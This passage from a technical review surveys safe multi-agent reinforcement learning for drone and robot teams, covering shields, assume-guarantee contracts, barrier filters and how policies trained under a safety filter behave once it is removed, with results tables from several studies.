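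The last row shows the benefit of a shield's memory. The agents had no memory and could not observe speeds, so an unshielded pair broke the rule more than once per episode. The shields inferred the speeds by tracking successive positions. The split shields also scored higher than the centralised one. A later paper by the same researchers suggests this is because a centralised shield may block an action in one episode and allow it in the next, depending on the teammate's choice. This makes the environment appear to keep changing during learning, whereas a split shield treats the same action consistently.

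The method still needs a centralised shield, so it has the same size limit as the method of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. For two agents, the shield had 71,130 states for the grid maps and 170,348 for the momentum task before the researchers removed duplicate and unreachable states. The method also needs a correct model of each world, and Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. Such bugs would presumably be more likely in a model of real drones in wind.

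### Four ways to relax the requirements

Later methods relax different parts of this arrangement. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) lets drones observe different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) adds a plan that the drones can follow from memory. The shields in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) need no human-written model or rule. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) keeps the communication but limits it to drones that are close together.

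| Method | What it needs in advance | Communication in flight | Largest team tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melcer and colleagues, 2022 | Model, rule, and the same safety-relevant observations for all drones | None | 2 |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2024 | Model, rule, and a description of what each drone can observe in each state | None | 2 |
| Yang and Yoshida, 2026 | The same, with the rule written as a plan of safe states | None | 3 |
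| Melcer and colleagues, 2025 | Training that tolerates violations, full observation, and a safe action in every state | None | 2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | Rule, and a model that may be learned | Within each group of nearby drones | 12 with a known model, 8 with a learned one |

### Drones that observe different things

A drone that cannot tell two states apart has to use the same list of allowed actions in both. That list can include only actions that are safe in both states, and there may be none.

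Melcer and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that have two actions each. For drones, the actions could be climbing and descending. In one state the rule requires both drones to take the same action, and in another it requires opposite actions. Only drone A can tell which state they are in. An algorithm that settles each state separately might decide that A always climbs. B would then have to climb in one state and descend in the other, but it cannot tell them apart. If instead B always climbs and A chooses its action according to the state, both states are safe.

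The algorithm therefore has to choose the lists for all states together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues hand the search to a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a set of true-or-false variables and conditions on them, and either finds values that meet every condition or proves that none exist. They use three conditions:

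- For each state, the solver selects one of the possible splits that cannot be enlarged. At the gap there are two, one for each drone that could have right of way.
- If the selected split excludes an action for a drone, that action is off for every observation the drone might have in that state.
- For every observation, at least one action stays on.

The program always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when shields may exist. For example, it considers only shields that remember a fixed number of past observations, and shields with a longer memory might work.

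In the hardest test, Flashlight, two agents cross a small grid where they see only adjacent cells and must move at every step. Each can switch on a light that shows everything within five cells for one step and then has to recharge. Neither the 2022 method nor a simpler algorithm that picks a split for each state independently can handle this case. The solver found safe shields, but their usefulness depended on memory. On a 6-by-6 grid with a three-step recharge, agents scored 65.4 with no memory and 74.9 with one remembered observation, against 84.7 with a centralised shield. With a six-step recharge, they scored −23.8 with no memory, 30.0 with one observation and 62.9 with two.

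The split takes much longer to compute when agents remember past observations. On the 6-by-6 grid it took under 0.1 seconds with no memory, 3 seconds with one observation and 273 seconds with two, when the solver handled almost 26 million variables. On a 10-by-10 grid with a four-step recharge, shields with one remembered observation kept the agents safe, but the average score of −55 suggests that they rarely or never reached their goals. Unshielded agents scored 49.8, with 6.4 violations per 100 episodes.

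In another test, the simpler algorithm was enough even though the agents saw each other only within two cells. They could stand still, and two agents further apart than that cannot collide in one step, so every action is safe when they are out of sight. For drones with momentum, the range of sight would also have to cover their braking distance.

### A plan that drones can follow blind

Yang and Yoshida consider an extreme case in which two agents see nothing. Their observations never change, so a shield that uses only the current observation has to give the same list of allowed actions at every step, and no single list gets both agents to their targets safely. The engineer can solve this with a timetable, a sequence of safe arrangements that leads both agents to their targets. Each agent's shield follows the sequence one step at a time.

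An engineer writes a plan in a small formal language with sequences, branches and loops. A program turns the plan into a joint shield and then into one shield per agent. Each agent's shield tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has observed so far, and permits only actions allowed in all of them.

The tests used two or three agents moving at random on grids of up to 5 by 5 cells. The table shows results on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves seven free cells. The careful plan has only one instruction, to keep moving to safe states. The detailed plan has a separate branch for each combination of observations. "Sight" is the number of cells an agent can see around it, and a shield failure means the shield found no action it could guarantee was safe.

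| Agents and sight | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | None | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 agents, sight 1 | Careful plan | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 agents, sight 1 | Detailed plan | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 agents, sight 0 | Detailed plan | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 agents, sight 1 | Detailed plan | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 agents, sight 2 | Detailed plan | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

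The zero collision rate for three agents is less reassuring than it looks, because a drone in the air must still act when its shield fails. Yang and Yoshida also count a collision only when two agents end a step in the same cell. Neighbours that swap cells therefore pass the test, although real drones would meet in the middle. Melcer and colleagues ban such swaps.

### Learning the shield from violations

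The shields in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* learn which actions are unsafe from a signal that reports each violation during training. For each agent i, a network gives every action a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the shield permits the actions that score above 0.5. The method also computes a score for each joint action a:

F(a) = max( G(a), min( F₁(a₁), …, Fₙ(aₙ) ) )

Here G is another learned function. Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0.01 for unsafe ones. Since F is the larger of the two terms, it can be low only if both are low, so at least one agent must give its own part of an unsafe joint action a low score. In the gap example, a low F for (go, go) means that A or B has a low score for "go". If it is B, F should still be high for the safe pair (wait, go), and G can make it high without raising B's score. One drone thus gets right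 of way without anyone assigning it. The method divides each agent's raw scores by the highest of them, so the best action always scores 1 and no list is empty.

Melcer and colleagues tested two agents on one of the grid maps and in two kitchens based on the video game Overcooked, where agents cook together in a cramped space. In all three, the shielded agents' violations fell to zero during training. On the grid map, agents without a shield first learned to crash into each other immediately, because each step carried a small penalty and a collision ended the episode. In the kitchens, agents with a large penalty for collisions failed to learn a useful policy. The shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, which kept colliding until late in training.

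Unlike a shield computed from a model, this one cannot prevent the violations it learns from. After training, its safety depends on how well its networks fit, and they may wrongly score a joint action that was rare in training.

Melcer and colleagues also state a more basic limit, which is that the method assumes every state has a safe action. They call states without one deadlock states. These differ from the stalls in the previous section, where each drone still has a permitted action. In the tailwind example, a drone three cells from the zone at speed 3 is in a deadlock state because it may enter the zone even if it brakes. The mistake was accelerating earlier, but the training data mark that action as safe because it caused no immediate violation. The researchers suggest learning a second function that predicts deadlock states and treating any action that leads to one as unsafe, but they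 leave this to future work. Until someone does this, the method does not suit drones with momentum.

### Shields that merge when drones meet

Xiao and colleagues aimed to remove the waiting at the borders between factored shields. In their method, a shield follows each agent and covers the states the agent could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that uses the whole group's states to judge its joint actions, and this shield splits again when the agents move apart. The method computes the shields during operation, so it doesn't need a list of safe states for the whole space.

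The merged shield cannot work without communication. The step that groups the agents also takes all their positions and proposed actions as input. If all the agents gather in one place, the merged shield becomes a centralised shield and needs as much computation as one, just when the team can least tolerate delay.

The look-ahead must also be long enough. With k = 1, the shield would let the drone in the tailwind example reach speed 3 three cells from the zone, because the drone is still outside it. The next shield would then have no safe action to allow. Xiao and colleagues prove that each shield keeps its agents safe while it lasts, but their proof does not guarantee that the next shield always has a safe action to start from.

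Four agents on grid maps had no collisions and took fewer steps than with factored shields. Teams of up to 12 also had no collisions in two simulated tasks with continuous movement and momentum. In one of these tasks, 12 agents trained with only a penalty had about 38 collisions in testing. Barrier filters also prevented every collision. Teams of 12 earned slightly less reward with these filters, but the difference was within the spread of the results.

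These runs used a known model and gave the agents a strong braking action. Xiao and colleagues then removed the braking action and trained a network to model how the agents move. With four and eight agents, the safety rate, evidently the share of time steps without a collision, stayed above 90 per cent. That was better than training with a penalty, but a 90 per cent rate would still mean a collision in one time step out of ten.

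## 2024–2026: Shields that let each drone rely on the others' promises

When two drones reach a gap that only one may enter, shields that guard against anything the other drone might do make both wait. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues gives one drone right of way but chooses that drone arbitrarily.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method from program verification, lets engineers make that choice deliberately. Before take-off, they assign each drone a promise, a local rule that the drone's own shield will enforce in flight. When they compute one drone's shield, they can then remove from the model everything that the other drones have promised not to do. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, which means that if A holds, component C ensures G. At the gap, two statements are enough:

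⟨nothing⟩ drone 2 ⟨drone 2 always waits⟩

⟨drone 2 always waits⟩ drone 1 ⟨the two never enter together⟩

Drone 2 can keep its promise whatever drone 1 does, because it only has to hover. Drone 1 may then wait or go. This restores the safe move (go, wait), where drone 1's action is listed first. The drones exchange no messages.

### Why the promises need an order

Shields may not guarantee safety when the drones' promises depend on each other in a circle. Suppose each of two drones promises only that they will never enter together. The engineer computes drone 1's shield in a model where drone 2 keeps this promise. That model contains no collisions, so the shield permits "go". Drone 2's shield permits "go" for the same reason. Both drones can then enter and collide, even though each calculation was correct under its assumption.

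Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this by numbering the agents and letting each rely only on agents with lower numbers. Agent 1 relies on no other agent, so its shield keeps its promise whatever the others do. Agent 2's shield relies only on agent 1's promise, which is certain to hold, and so on up the list. Each shield is computed to account for every way the earlier agents could keep their promises. Those agents' actual shields can only rule out some of these ways, so the result still holds.

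Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives at random, and every second each of the other nine brakes, coasts or accelerates. Each must stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without touching it. A car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Cars that touch stop and can no longer be controlled.

The obvious local rule is for each car to keep a safe distance from the car in front, but only the rear car's shield can enforce it unaided. Any other car might be hit from behind and forced to stop, and if the car ahead then reversed, it couldn't get out of the way. Measuring the distance to the car behind doesn't solve this. The rear car therefore promises never to hit the car in front of it. That car relies on this promise and makes the same one to the next car, and so on up the line.

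Some promises have to be stricter than the team's rule. In a second example, ten chemical production units feed each other and two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the tanks of the last two units, 9 and 10, must never run dry. Unit 9 can't ensure this alone because its one outside supplier may deliver less than its consumer draws. Every unit therefore promises not to run dry, although the team's rule requires this only of units 9 and 10.

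Each shield covers only what its agent observes, so it needs little computation. For three cars, the researchers stopped computing a centralised shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent done. When they cut the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute and the local one took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars could use copies of it.

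Engineers have to write the promises themselves, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". The method also fails when the drones cannot be put in an order. For example, if eight drones circle a perimeter and each relies on the one behind not to hit it, there is no drone to start from.

### Training one agent after another

In ordinary multi-agent training, all the policies change at once, so each agent learns alongside teammates whose behavior keeps changing. Brorholt and colleagues instead train agents one at a time where possible. One agent depends on another if the other's actions can change what it observes. With the shields on, no car can be hit from behind, so a car's observations depend only on its own actions and those of the cars ahead. The car directly behind the front car therefore learns first. The researchers then fix its policy and train the next car back to follow it, so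 training moves from the front of the line to the back, in the opposite direction to the promises.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that each policy's observations have the same distribution in training as in the finished team. If every agent also finds its unique best policy, no agent can do better unless another does worse. This does not guarantee the best result for the team, because each agent minimises only its own cost.

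In the ten-car test, the score was the sum of the distances between cars over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. Shielded agents trained one after another scored 26,435, an average of about 29 metres between cars. Shielded cars that acted at random averaged about 80 metres, and a single policy trained to control all the cars did barely better. The researchers also trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a widely used method with a centralised critic, and penalised them for breaking the rule. These agents often scored above 100,000, mostly because of the penalties, but the best run scored 16,854 because its cars drove very close together, at the risk of crashing. At least part of the shielded cars' extra distance therefore results from ensuring that they never crash.

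In the chemical plant, where the cost came from buying material, the agents trained one after another reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best MAPPO run and 292 for a single shielded policy.

### Checking a whole set of promises at once

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for an order. A contract in their method is a set of local promises, one per agent, and every agent may rely on all the others. Their program does the following before training:

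1. It lists candidate contracts. Each promise is a short formula in a part of LTL that can express only safety properties.
2. It checks that the promises together imply the team's rule, and drops the contract if they don't.
3. It turns each promise into an automaton with an error state and combines these automata with a model of the environment.
4. Starting from all the combined states, it repeatedly removes any state in which an agent has broken its promise. It also removes any state in which it can't give every agent a non-empty list of actions such that all combinations lead only to remaining states.
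5. If the starting state is still there at the end, it certifies the contract and gives each agent its own list, or mask, for every remaining state.

Each drone's guarantee depends on the others' promises, but the proof isn't circular, because step 4 checks every combination of actions that the lists allow. If both drones at the gap promise only that they never enter together, lists that allow both to go fail the check, since (go, go) breaks the promise, and the program has to shorten one list. It chooses the lists with the most actions in total, but the two options at the gap tie, so a fixed ordering of the actions decides which drone gets right of way.

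With a stricter contract, the ordering no longer determines which drone may go. Under the contract "drone 2 always waits", any list that lets drone 2 go leads to the error state, so drone 2's list is {wait} and drone 1's is {wait, go}. The contract "drone 1 always waits" restores (wait, go). No single contract can allow both (go, wait) and (wait, go) in the same state, but the program can certify both contracts, and a later step can choose between them by comparing rewards.

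A promise that drone 2 always waits is crude, because it keeps drone 2 on this side of the wall for the whole flight. A promise that it waits until drone 1 is through would be more useful. The researchers' formal language can express this with a weaker form of "until", which does not require drone 1 ever to go through, but their experiments left this operator out of the search. Any such condition therefore had to be built into the basic statements used to make the promises.

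The check in step 4 also takes a lot of computation. A list may contain just one action, so the check keeps every state with at least one safe joint action. These are the same states that a centralised shield for those promises would keep, and the program has to search the whole team's state space to find them. Adalat and colleagues therefore tested only a platoon of three cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and gaps under 20 metres, whereas Brorholt and colleagues tested ten cars, with speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps of up to 200 metres.

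As with the split shields of Melcer and colleagues, each drone must also be able to work out its own list without messages. Adalat and colleagues state this as a separate condition, so a certified contract alone does not show that the drones can operate without radio.

### Letting reward choose the contract

Permitting more actions doesn't always increase the team's reward. Many of the extra actions may be poor, and a stricter contract can make a useful manoeuvre easier to learn. Adalat and colleagues therefore choose between certified contracts with a bandit algorithm, which tries the options and learns which ones bring the team the most reward.

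The agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records their average reward. It tries every contract once. After that, it picks the contract with the highest value of

recent average reward + β √( log(1 + N) / n )

where n counts the blocks run under that contract and N counts all blocks, with older blocks counting for less. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials. Suppose β = 1, one contract has n = 4 and an average reward of 8, and another has n = 1 and an average of 7.5. The values are 8.67 and 8.84, so the algorithm tries the second contract again. Older results count for less because the policies are still learning, and a contract that did badly early on may do better later.

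The bandit can't make the team unsafe, because it chooses only from certified contracts. It might settle on a poor one, though, since the researchers have not proved that it finds the best one. They do prove that if a certified contract permits the best safe policy, a good enough search over contracts and policies can reach that policy. Whether the library contains such a contract depends on which candidates the program tried.

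### A warehouse where no action is safe alone

A drone at the gap can always fall back on waiting. Adalat and colleagues describe a warehouse task in which a robot cannot always wait, because an unloaded robot must not remain in the cell directly in front of a robot carrying a requested shelf.

A simplified case shows how the blocking robot's list becomes empty. The blocker and the carrier behind it can each stay or move into the same side bay. If both head for the bay, the simulator cancels both moves.

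| | Carrier stays | Carrier moves to bay |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker stays | Breach | Safe |
| Blocker moves to bay | Safe | Breach, because neither robot moves |

Each of the blocker's actions leads to a breach for one of the carrier's choices, so a shield that permits only actions that are safe whatever the carrier does permits none of them. If the carrier promises to stay, the blocker can safely move to the bay.

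Engineers can check before deployment whether a shield could leave a drone with no permitted action. Yang and Yoshida's local shields sometimes ran out of actions. They bound the probability of this for any policy using a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour a model allows. Adalat and colleagues' check rejects any contract that could leave an agent without a permitted action.

The warehouse is one of six small simulated worlds in the evaluation. In three of them, the team's rule allows no independent shields, which are safe whatever the teammates do.

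| World | Team rule | Independent shields possible | Contracts searched | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | Every gap stays within limits | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Foraging | No failed attempt to lift food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Trains | No train is ever deadlocked | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Warehouse | No robot blocks a loaded one | No | 1,369 | 16 |
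| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back | No | 2 | 1 |

In Connector, agents draw paths across a grid, and one agent can't force another off its reserved route. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to the goal. Unless the door-holders promise to stay, a door might shut behind the runner. Only one contract passed in Pressure Plate, so the bandit had no alternatives to choose from.

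Of the 15 algorithm variants, eight have no shield, five have ordinary shields and two have contracts. Some of the unshielded variants train under a constraint on violations. The researchers ran each variant three times per world for a million steps, but left four of the five variants with ordinary shields out of the warehouse and Connector. Where independent shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more than agents with independent shields and came close to the reward of a shielded learner that controls the whole team centrally. Training with contracts took no longer than training with independent shields, not counting the time to build the library.

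This comparison supports contracts less than it may appear to, because the independent shields are a weak baseline. Melcer and colleagues' algorithm keeps at least one safe joint action in each state. It should also work in the warehouse if the robots share the relevant observations, but the 15 variants do not appear to include it. The experiments show that relying on teammates is better than guarding against everything they might do, but not how much the promises add to a fixed right of way.

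### Promises to finish a job

All of these promises concern what an agent must not do, so a team can keep them and still achieve nothing. In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) use contracts in which an agent promises to complete a subtask within a time limit with at least a given probability. For each subtask, an automaton tracks whether the team may need that subtask later, needs it now or no longer needs it.

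In the main test, a king, a rook and a knight move as in chess through a maze, pressing plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The program assigns subtasks to the pieces, trains the pieces, estimates their success rates and reassigns subtasks where a piece falls short. On the first route it tried, the king succeeded at one plate in 1 per cent of trials, so the program switched to another route and later gave some plates there to other pieces. The final plan has six steps with estimated success rates between 98 and 100 per cent, which multiply to about 96 per cent for the whole plan.

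The rates are averages from test runs, and Klukas and Neary note that they are not certified lower bounds on the worst case. The method blocks no actions, so it is not a shield. It runs one subtask at a time while the other agents stay idle, and it assumes that idle agents don't interfere. Its most useful feature for a swarm is that any agent able to meet a contract can replace another without changes to the rest of the plan, but so far the researchers have reassigned subtasks only during training.

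### When a teammate is lost or breaks its promise

None of the shielded tests modelled flight. Adalat and colleagues used two or three controlled agents, mostly on grids such as 5 by 5 or 7 by 4 cells. Their proof, like the one for a single-agent shield, needs a finite model that includes every possible outcome. But according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, engineers seldom know even the safety-relevant part of a system's dynamics.

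The proof also requires the team to keep one contract for a whole episode, which for a drone would usually mean a whole flight. If the two drones at the gap switched mid-flight from "drone 2 always waits" to "drone 1 always waits", and drone 2 received the message one step before drone 1, both would be allowed to go during that step. During training, the agents can agree on a new contract between episodes, when none of them is moving.

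Most importantly, the safety theorem assumes that every agent takes an action from its own list at every step. If one drone crashes, loses power or runs tampered software, the guarantee no longer holds for any drone in the team. Adalat and colleagues did not test the loss of a teammate, and the consequences would depend on what that teammate had promised. A drone that promised to stay out of a gap still keeps its promise if it lands with a flat battery. But if a door-holder in Pressure Plate leaves its plate, the door closes behind a runner whose shield relied on the holder's promise when it let the runner through.

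Brorholt and colleagues order the promises, so a failure invalidates less of the proof. Agents earlier in the order than the one that failed keep their guarantees because their shields never relied on it. The platoon's order starts at the back, however, so a fault in the rear car undermines the guarantee of every controlled car ahead of it.

Before take-off, engineers could certify a spare contract for the loss of each drone, so a team of ten would need ten. The surviving drones would have to detect the loss and switch contracts at the same step, from a state that the spare contract covers. The single-agent system of Georgescu and colleagues detects when an assumption fails, but neither Brorholt and colleagues nor Adalat and colleagues describe a similar check on teammates' promises.

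## 2025–2026: Training with the filter on and flying with it off

The shields and filters described so far must be computed during flight, and many of the team versions also need messages between drones. If a policy learned the limits the filter enforces during training, the drones might be able to fly without it. Whether that works depends on what the policy learns while the filter is correcting its mistakes.

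### Policies that come to depend on the filter

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to test whether a policy trained with a wrapper still behaves well without it. They had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning from the original code, but almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when they compared the methods under the same conditions.

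The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The wrapper enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. Some versions switch to a backup controller when the agent is about to break the limit, and others make the smallest possible change to the agent's action, as a barrier filter does.

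The researchers trained agents in five ways: without a wrapper; without a wrapper but with a penalty for breaking the rules; with a wrapper; with a wrapper and a penalty each time it intervened; and with a wrapper, where the learning algorithm recorded the corrected action as the agent's own. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and ten random seeds for each combination. PPO learns only from actions the current policy has just taken, while SAC also reuses older experience. They tested the finished agents with the wrapper on and off. The table shows the share of successful dockings for agents trained with PPO and one of the backup-controller wrappers.

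| Task | Penalty for interventions | Wrapper on | Wrapper off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes come to depend on the safety filter. Whether this happened varied with the random seed, and penalizing agents when the filter intervened made it less likely. Hamilton's group did not test how large the penalty should be.

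Success rates can also hide agents' dependence on a wrapper. With another wrapper, 2D agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 85 per cent of tests with the wrapper on and 83 per cent with it off. With it off, however, they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 time steps in an average test, while agents trained with the penalty broke it on about one step per test.

Overall, the agents that performed best without a wrapper had trained without one and been penalized for each violation. This is a reasonable option in a simulator, where violations do no damage, but it isn't available to a team that has to train on real aircraft.

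Recording the corrected action worked badly with PPO: in the 2D docking test, none of the PPO agents trained this way docked, even with the wrapper on. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that frequent corrections near the limits kept the agents from exploring. Another likely cause is that PPO weighs each recorded action by the probability that the current policy would choose it, which makes little sense for an action the policy did not choose. SAC agents trained the same way balanced the pendulum without difficulty.

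### Why the learner cannot tell unsafe proposals apart

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain how a filter can interfere with learning. Suppose a drone is 1 metre from the boundary of its safe set and α is 0.5 per second, so the filter lets it approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. Training then goes like this:

1. The policy proposes 2 metres per second towards the boundary, and the filter reduces this to 0.5.
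2. The drone moves at 0.5 metres per second and receives the reward for that movement.
3. On other occasions the policy proposes 1 or 0.6 metres per second. The filter again outputs 0.5, so the drone reaches the same state and receives the same reward.
4. The critic, which estimates the future reward of each proposal, learns the same value for 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 2.
5. The algorithm improves the policy by moving its proposals in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises. Above 0.5 the estimate is flat, so nothing moves the proposal back down.

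When the filter maps many proposed actions to one executed action, the learner can't distinguish the unsafe proposals from the safe ones. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter is later removed, the drone flies at 2 metres per second.

Aliasing can also do harm while the filter is on. If the best speed here were 0.2 metres per second, a policy that proposes 2 would have no gradient leading it down to 0.2, and the drone would keep flying at 0.5. In two dimensions, the filter changes only the component of the command that points towards the boundary, so the learner still gets information about sideways motion. But where two limits meet at a corner, the filter turns a wedge of proposals into a single command.

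An engineer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy network. The critic then rates only executed commands, but the training algorithm has to calculate how each command changes with the proposal. For one active constraint a·u ≥ b, the filter's correction formula gives the derivative

∂u/∂u₀ = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this by a gives zero, so a change in the proposal along a doesn't change the command, and the learning signal in that direction disappears.

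Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same whether the filter is inside or outside the policy. For algorithms that sample actions at random and use a critic that rates only states, even the training updates are identical. The two placements differ for algorithms whose policy outputs a single action for each state. In simulations that included a quadrotor balancing task, putting the filter inside such a policy often led to worse results, and several training runs failed to converge. With the filter outside, the flat region hinders learning only if the critic has learned it accurately. An inaccurate critic may accidentally leave a slope there, which can help learning.

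### Penalties and barrier-based rewards

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty in proportion to the square of the correction:

w‖u₀ − u‖²

With w = 1, the penalty in the example is 0.01 for a proposal of 0.6 metres per second, 0.25 for 1 and 2.25 for 2. The critic's estimate now falls as the proposal gets faster, so the learner has a gradient to follow. A fixed penalty for each intervention is less informative because it is the same for proposals of 0.6 and 2.

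Because the critic adds up expected future penalties, the penalty also teaches the policy to avoid places where the filter often intervenes, as well as unsafe commands. This helped in the balancing tasks of Markgraf and colleagues, because the safest states were also the ones the task required. In a navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, it slightly lowered the performance of one of the two algorithms. In the pendulum task, setting w too high made results considerably worse.

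For a filter inside the network, the researchers either added a second critic that estimates future corrections or added a training term that penalizes the current one. In every task, at least one of these versions matched or beat the ordinary penalty for single-action policies. But training with the filter inside the network took 3 to 12 times as long.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter during training and add a reward based on its barrier condition:

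r = min(a·u₀ − b, 0) + exp(−‖u₀ − u‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term is negative when the proposal breaks the filter's condition, and the rest is negative when the filter changes the proposal. With σ = 0.5, a proposal of 2 metres per second scores about −2.5, a proposal of 1 metre per second scores −1.13, and a proposal of 0.6 metres per second scores −0.14. Any proposal that the filter does not change scores zero.

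They tested this on a single simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test layouts in which the agent succeeded.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary reward | – | 51.4% |
| Filter, ordinary reward | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| No filter, barrier-based reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier-based reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

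The agent trained with a filter and an ordinary reward did worse without the filter than an agent that had never had one. Yang and colleagues present the filter and their reward as complementary, but the reward accounts for nearly all the improvement when the filter is off (91.9 per cent for the reward alone, 92.7 with both). The filter did prevent violations during training, and it helped the policy cope with random disturbances to the agent's motion. Under those disturbances, the policy trained with both succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts, against 87.6 for the reward alone.

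Even the best policy in the table failed about 6 more times per 100 runs without the filter.

Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because their humanoid robot had limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. Without the filter, the robot walked around obstacles when its operator's commands would have led it into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without their method could not do.

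### Labels for states that filtered flights never reach

Gadipudi and colleagues applied the idea to drone teams. They wanted to use a single central filter to prevent collisions in training and produce a policy that each drone could run alone in flight. The central filter has a constraint for every pair of drones, and its computing time rose from 0.3 milliseconds for three drones to 16.9 for twenty. That is about a third of the 50 milliseconds between commands, not counting the time to collect every drone's state and proposed command. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per drone at any team size.

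They first trained a policy using SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the filter on and no penalty for its corrections. When they removed the filter, three drones among four obstacles had a collision in 98.3 per cent of episodes.

Their method deals with aliasing by learning only from executed actions, so the critic never has to rate a proposal that the filter changed. The policy then imitates the executed actions, giving more weight to those that led to better results than usual and those that the filter corrected. Unlike Hamilton and colleagues' PPO agents, these agents can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. Collisions fell to 8 per cent of episodes.

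The remaining collisions happen because the training data contain no near misses. If two drones that control their acceleration are 3 metres apart, with a minimum separation of 2 metres and α₁ = 0.5, the filter never lets them close at more than 0.5 metres per second, so no recorded flight shows them closing at 2 metres per second. Without the filter, a small error by the policy can lead to such a state, and the policy has never learned what to do there.

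The researchers therefore create these states artificially. The program keeps the obstacles and goals from a recorded situation and places drones within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other, heading towards it. A simple steering rule proposes a command for each drone, the central filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the result. The filter can label these states without a collision because no drone has to fly in them, even in simulation. Of the states labelled this way, 40 per cent are artificial and the rest are recorded, half of them with random changes.

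The table shows how much each part contributes for drones that control their acceleration and sense only within 3 metres. All the policies trained with three drones and four obstacles and flew without a filter. The sixteen-drone test had two obstacles.

| Training | 3 drones: episodes with a collision | 3 drones: goals reached | 16 drones: episodes with a collision | 16 drones: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
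| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Filter labels only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| SAC and filter labels | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Full method | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Most of the safety comes from the labels. At sixteen drones, the policy trained on labels alone had fewer collisions than the full method, but fewer of its drones reached their goals. The balance between avoiding collisions and reaching goals depends on how heavily training weights the labels. At sixteen drones, doubling their weight cut the full method's collision rate from 7 to 1.3 per cent, with almost no drop in goals reached, while reducing the weight to a fifth of its original value raised the collision rate to 36 per cent.

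The 1,800 episodes without a collision all came from policies with local sensing. Policies that could observe the whole scene had collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes with three drones and four obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two sets of policies also used different kinds of network. When they gave the local-sensing network unlimited range in a separate test, it had no collisions in this setting either, so the network is the more likely explanation.

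The researchers also trained a team version of CBF-RL. It matched their method in some tests with one drone. With three drones, four obstacles and local sensing, however, 44 per cent of episodes had a collision and only 11 per cent of drones reached their goals. In a crowded space, every route brings a drone near something, so the barrier-based reward discourages all of them. The comparison may be a little unfair to CBF-RL, since the researchers rebuilt it on SAC and tried only three settings for its reward.

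### From the training loss to a collision bound

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a link between the error on the filter's labels and the risk of collision, for drones that control their velocity. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's command exceeds the filter's limit. The argument has four steps:

1. The training loss measures the average squared difference between the policy's commands and the filter's labels.
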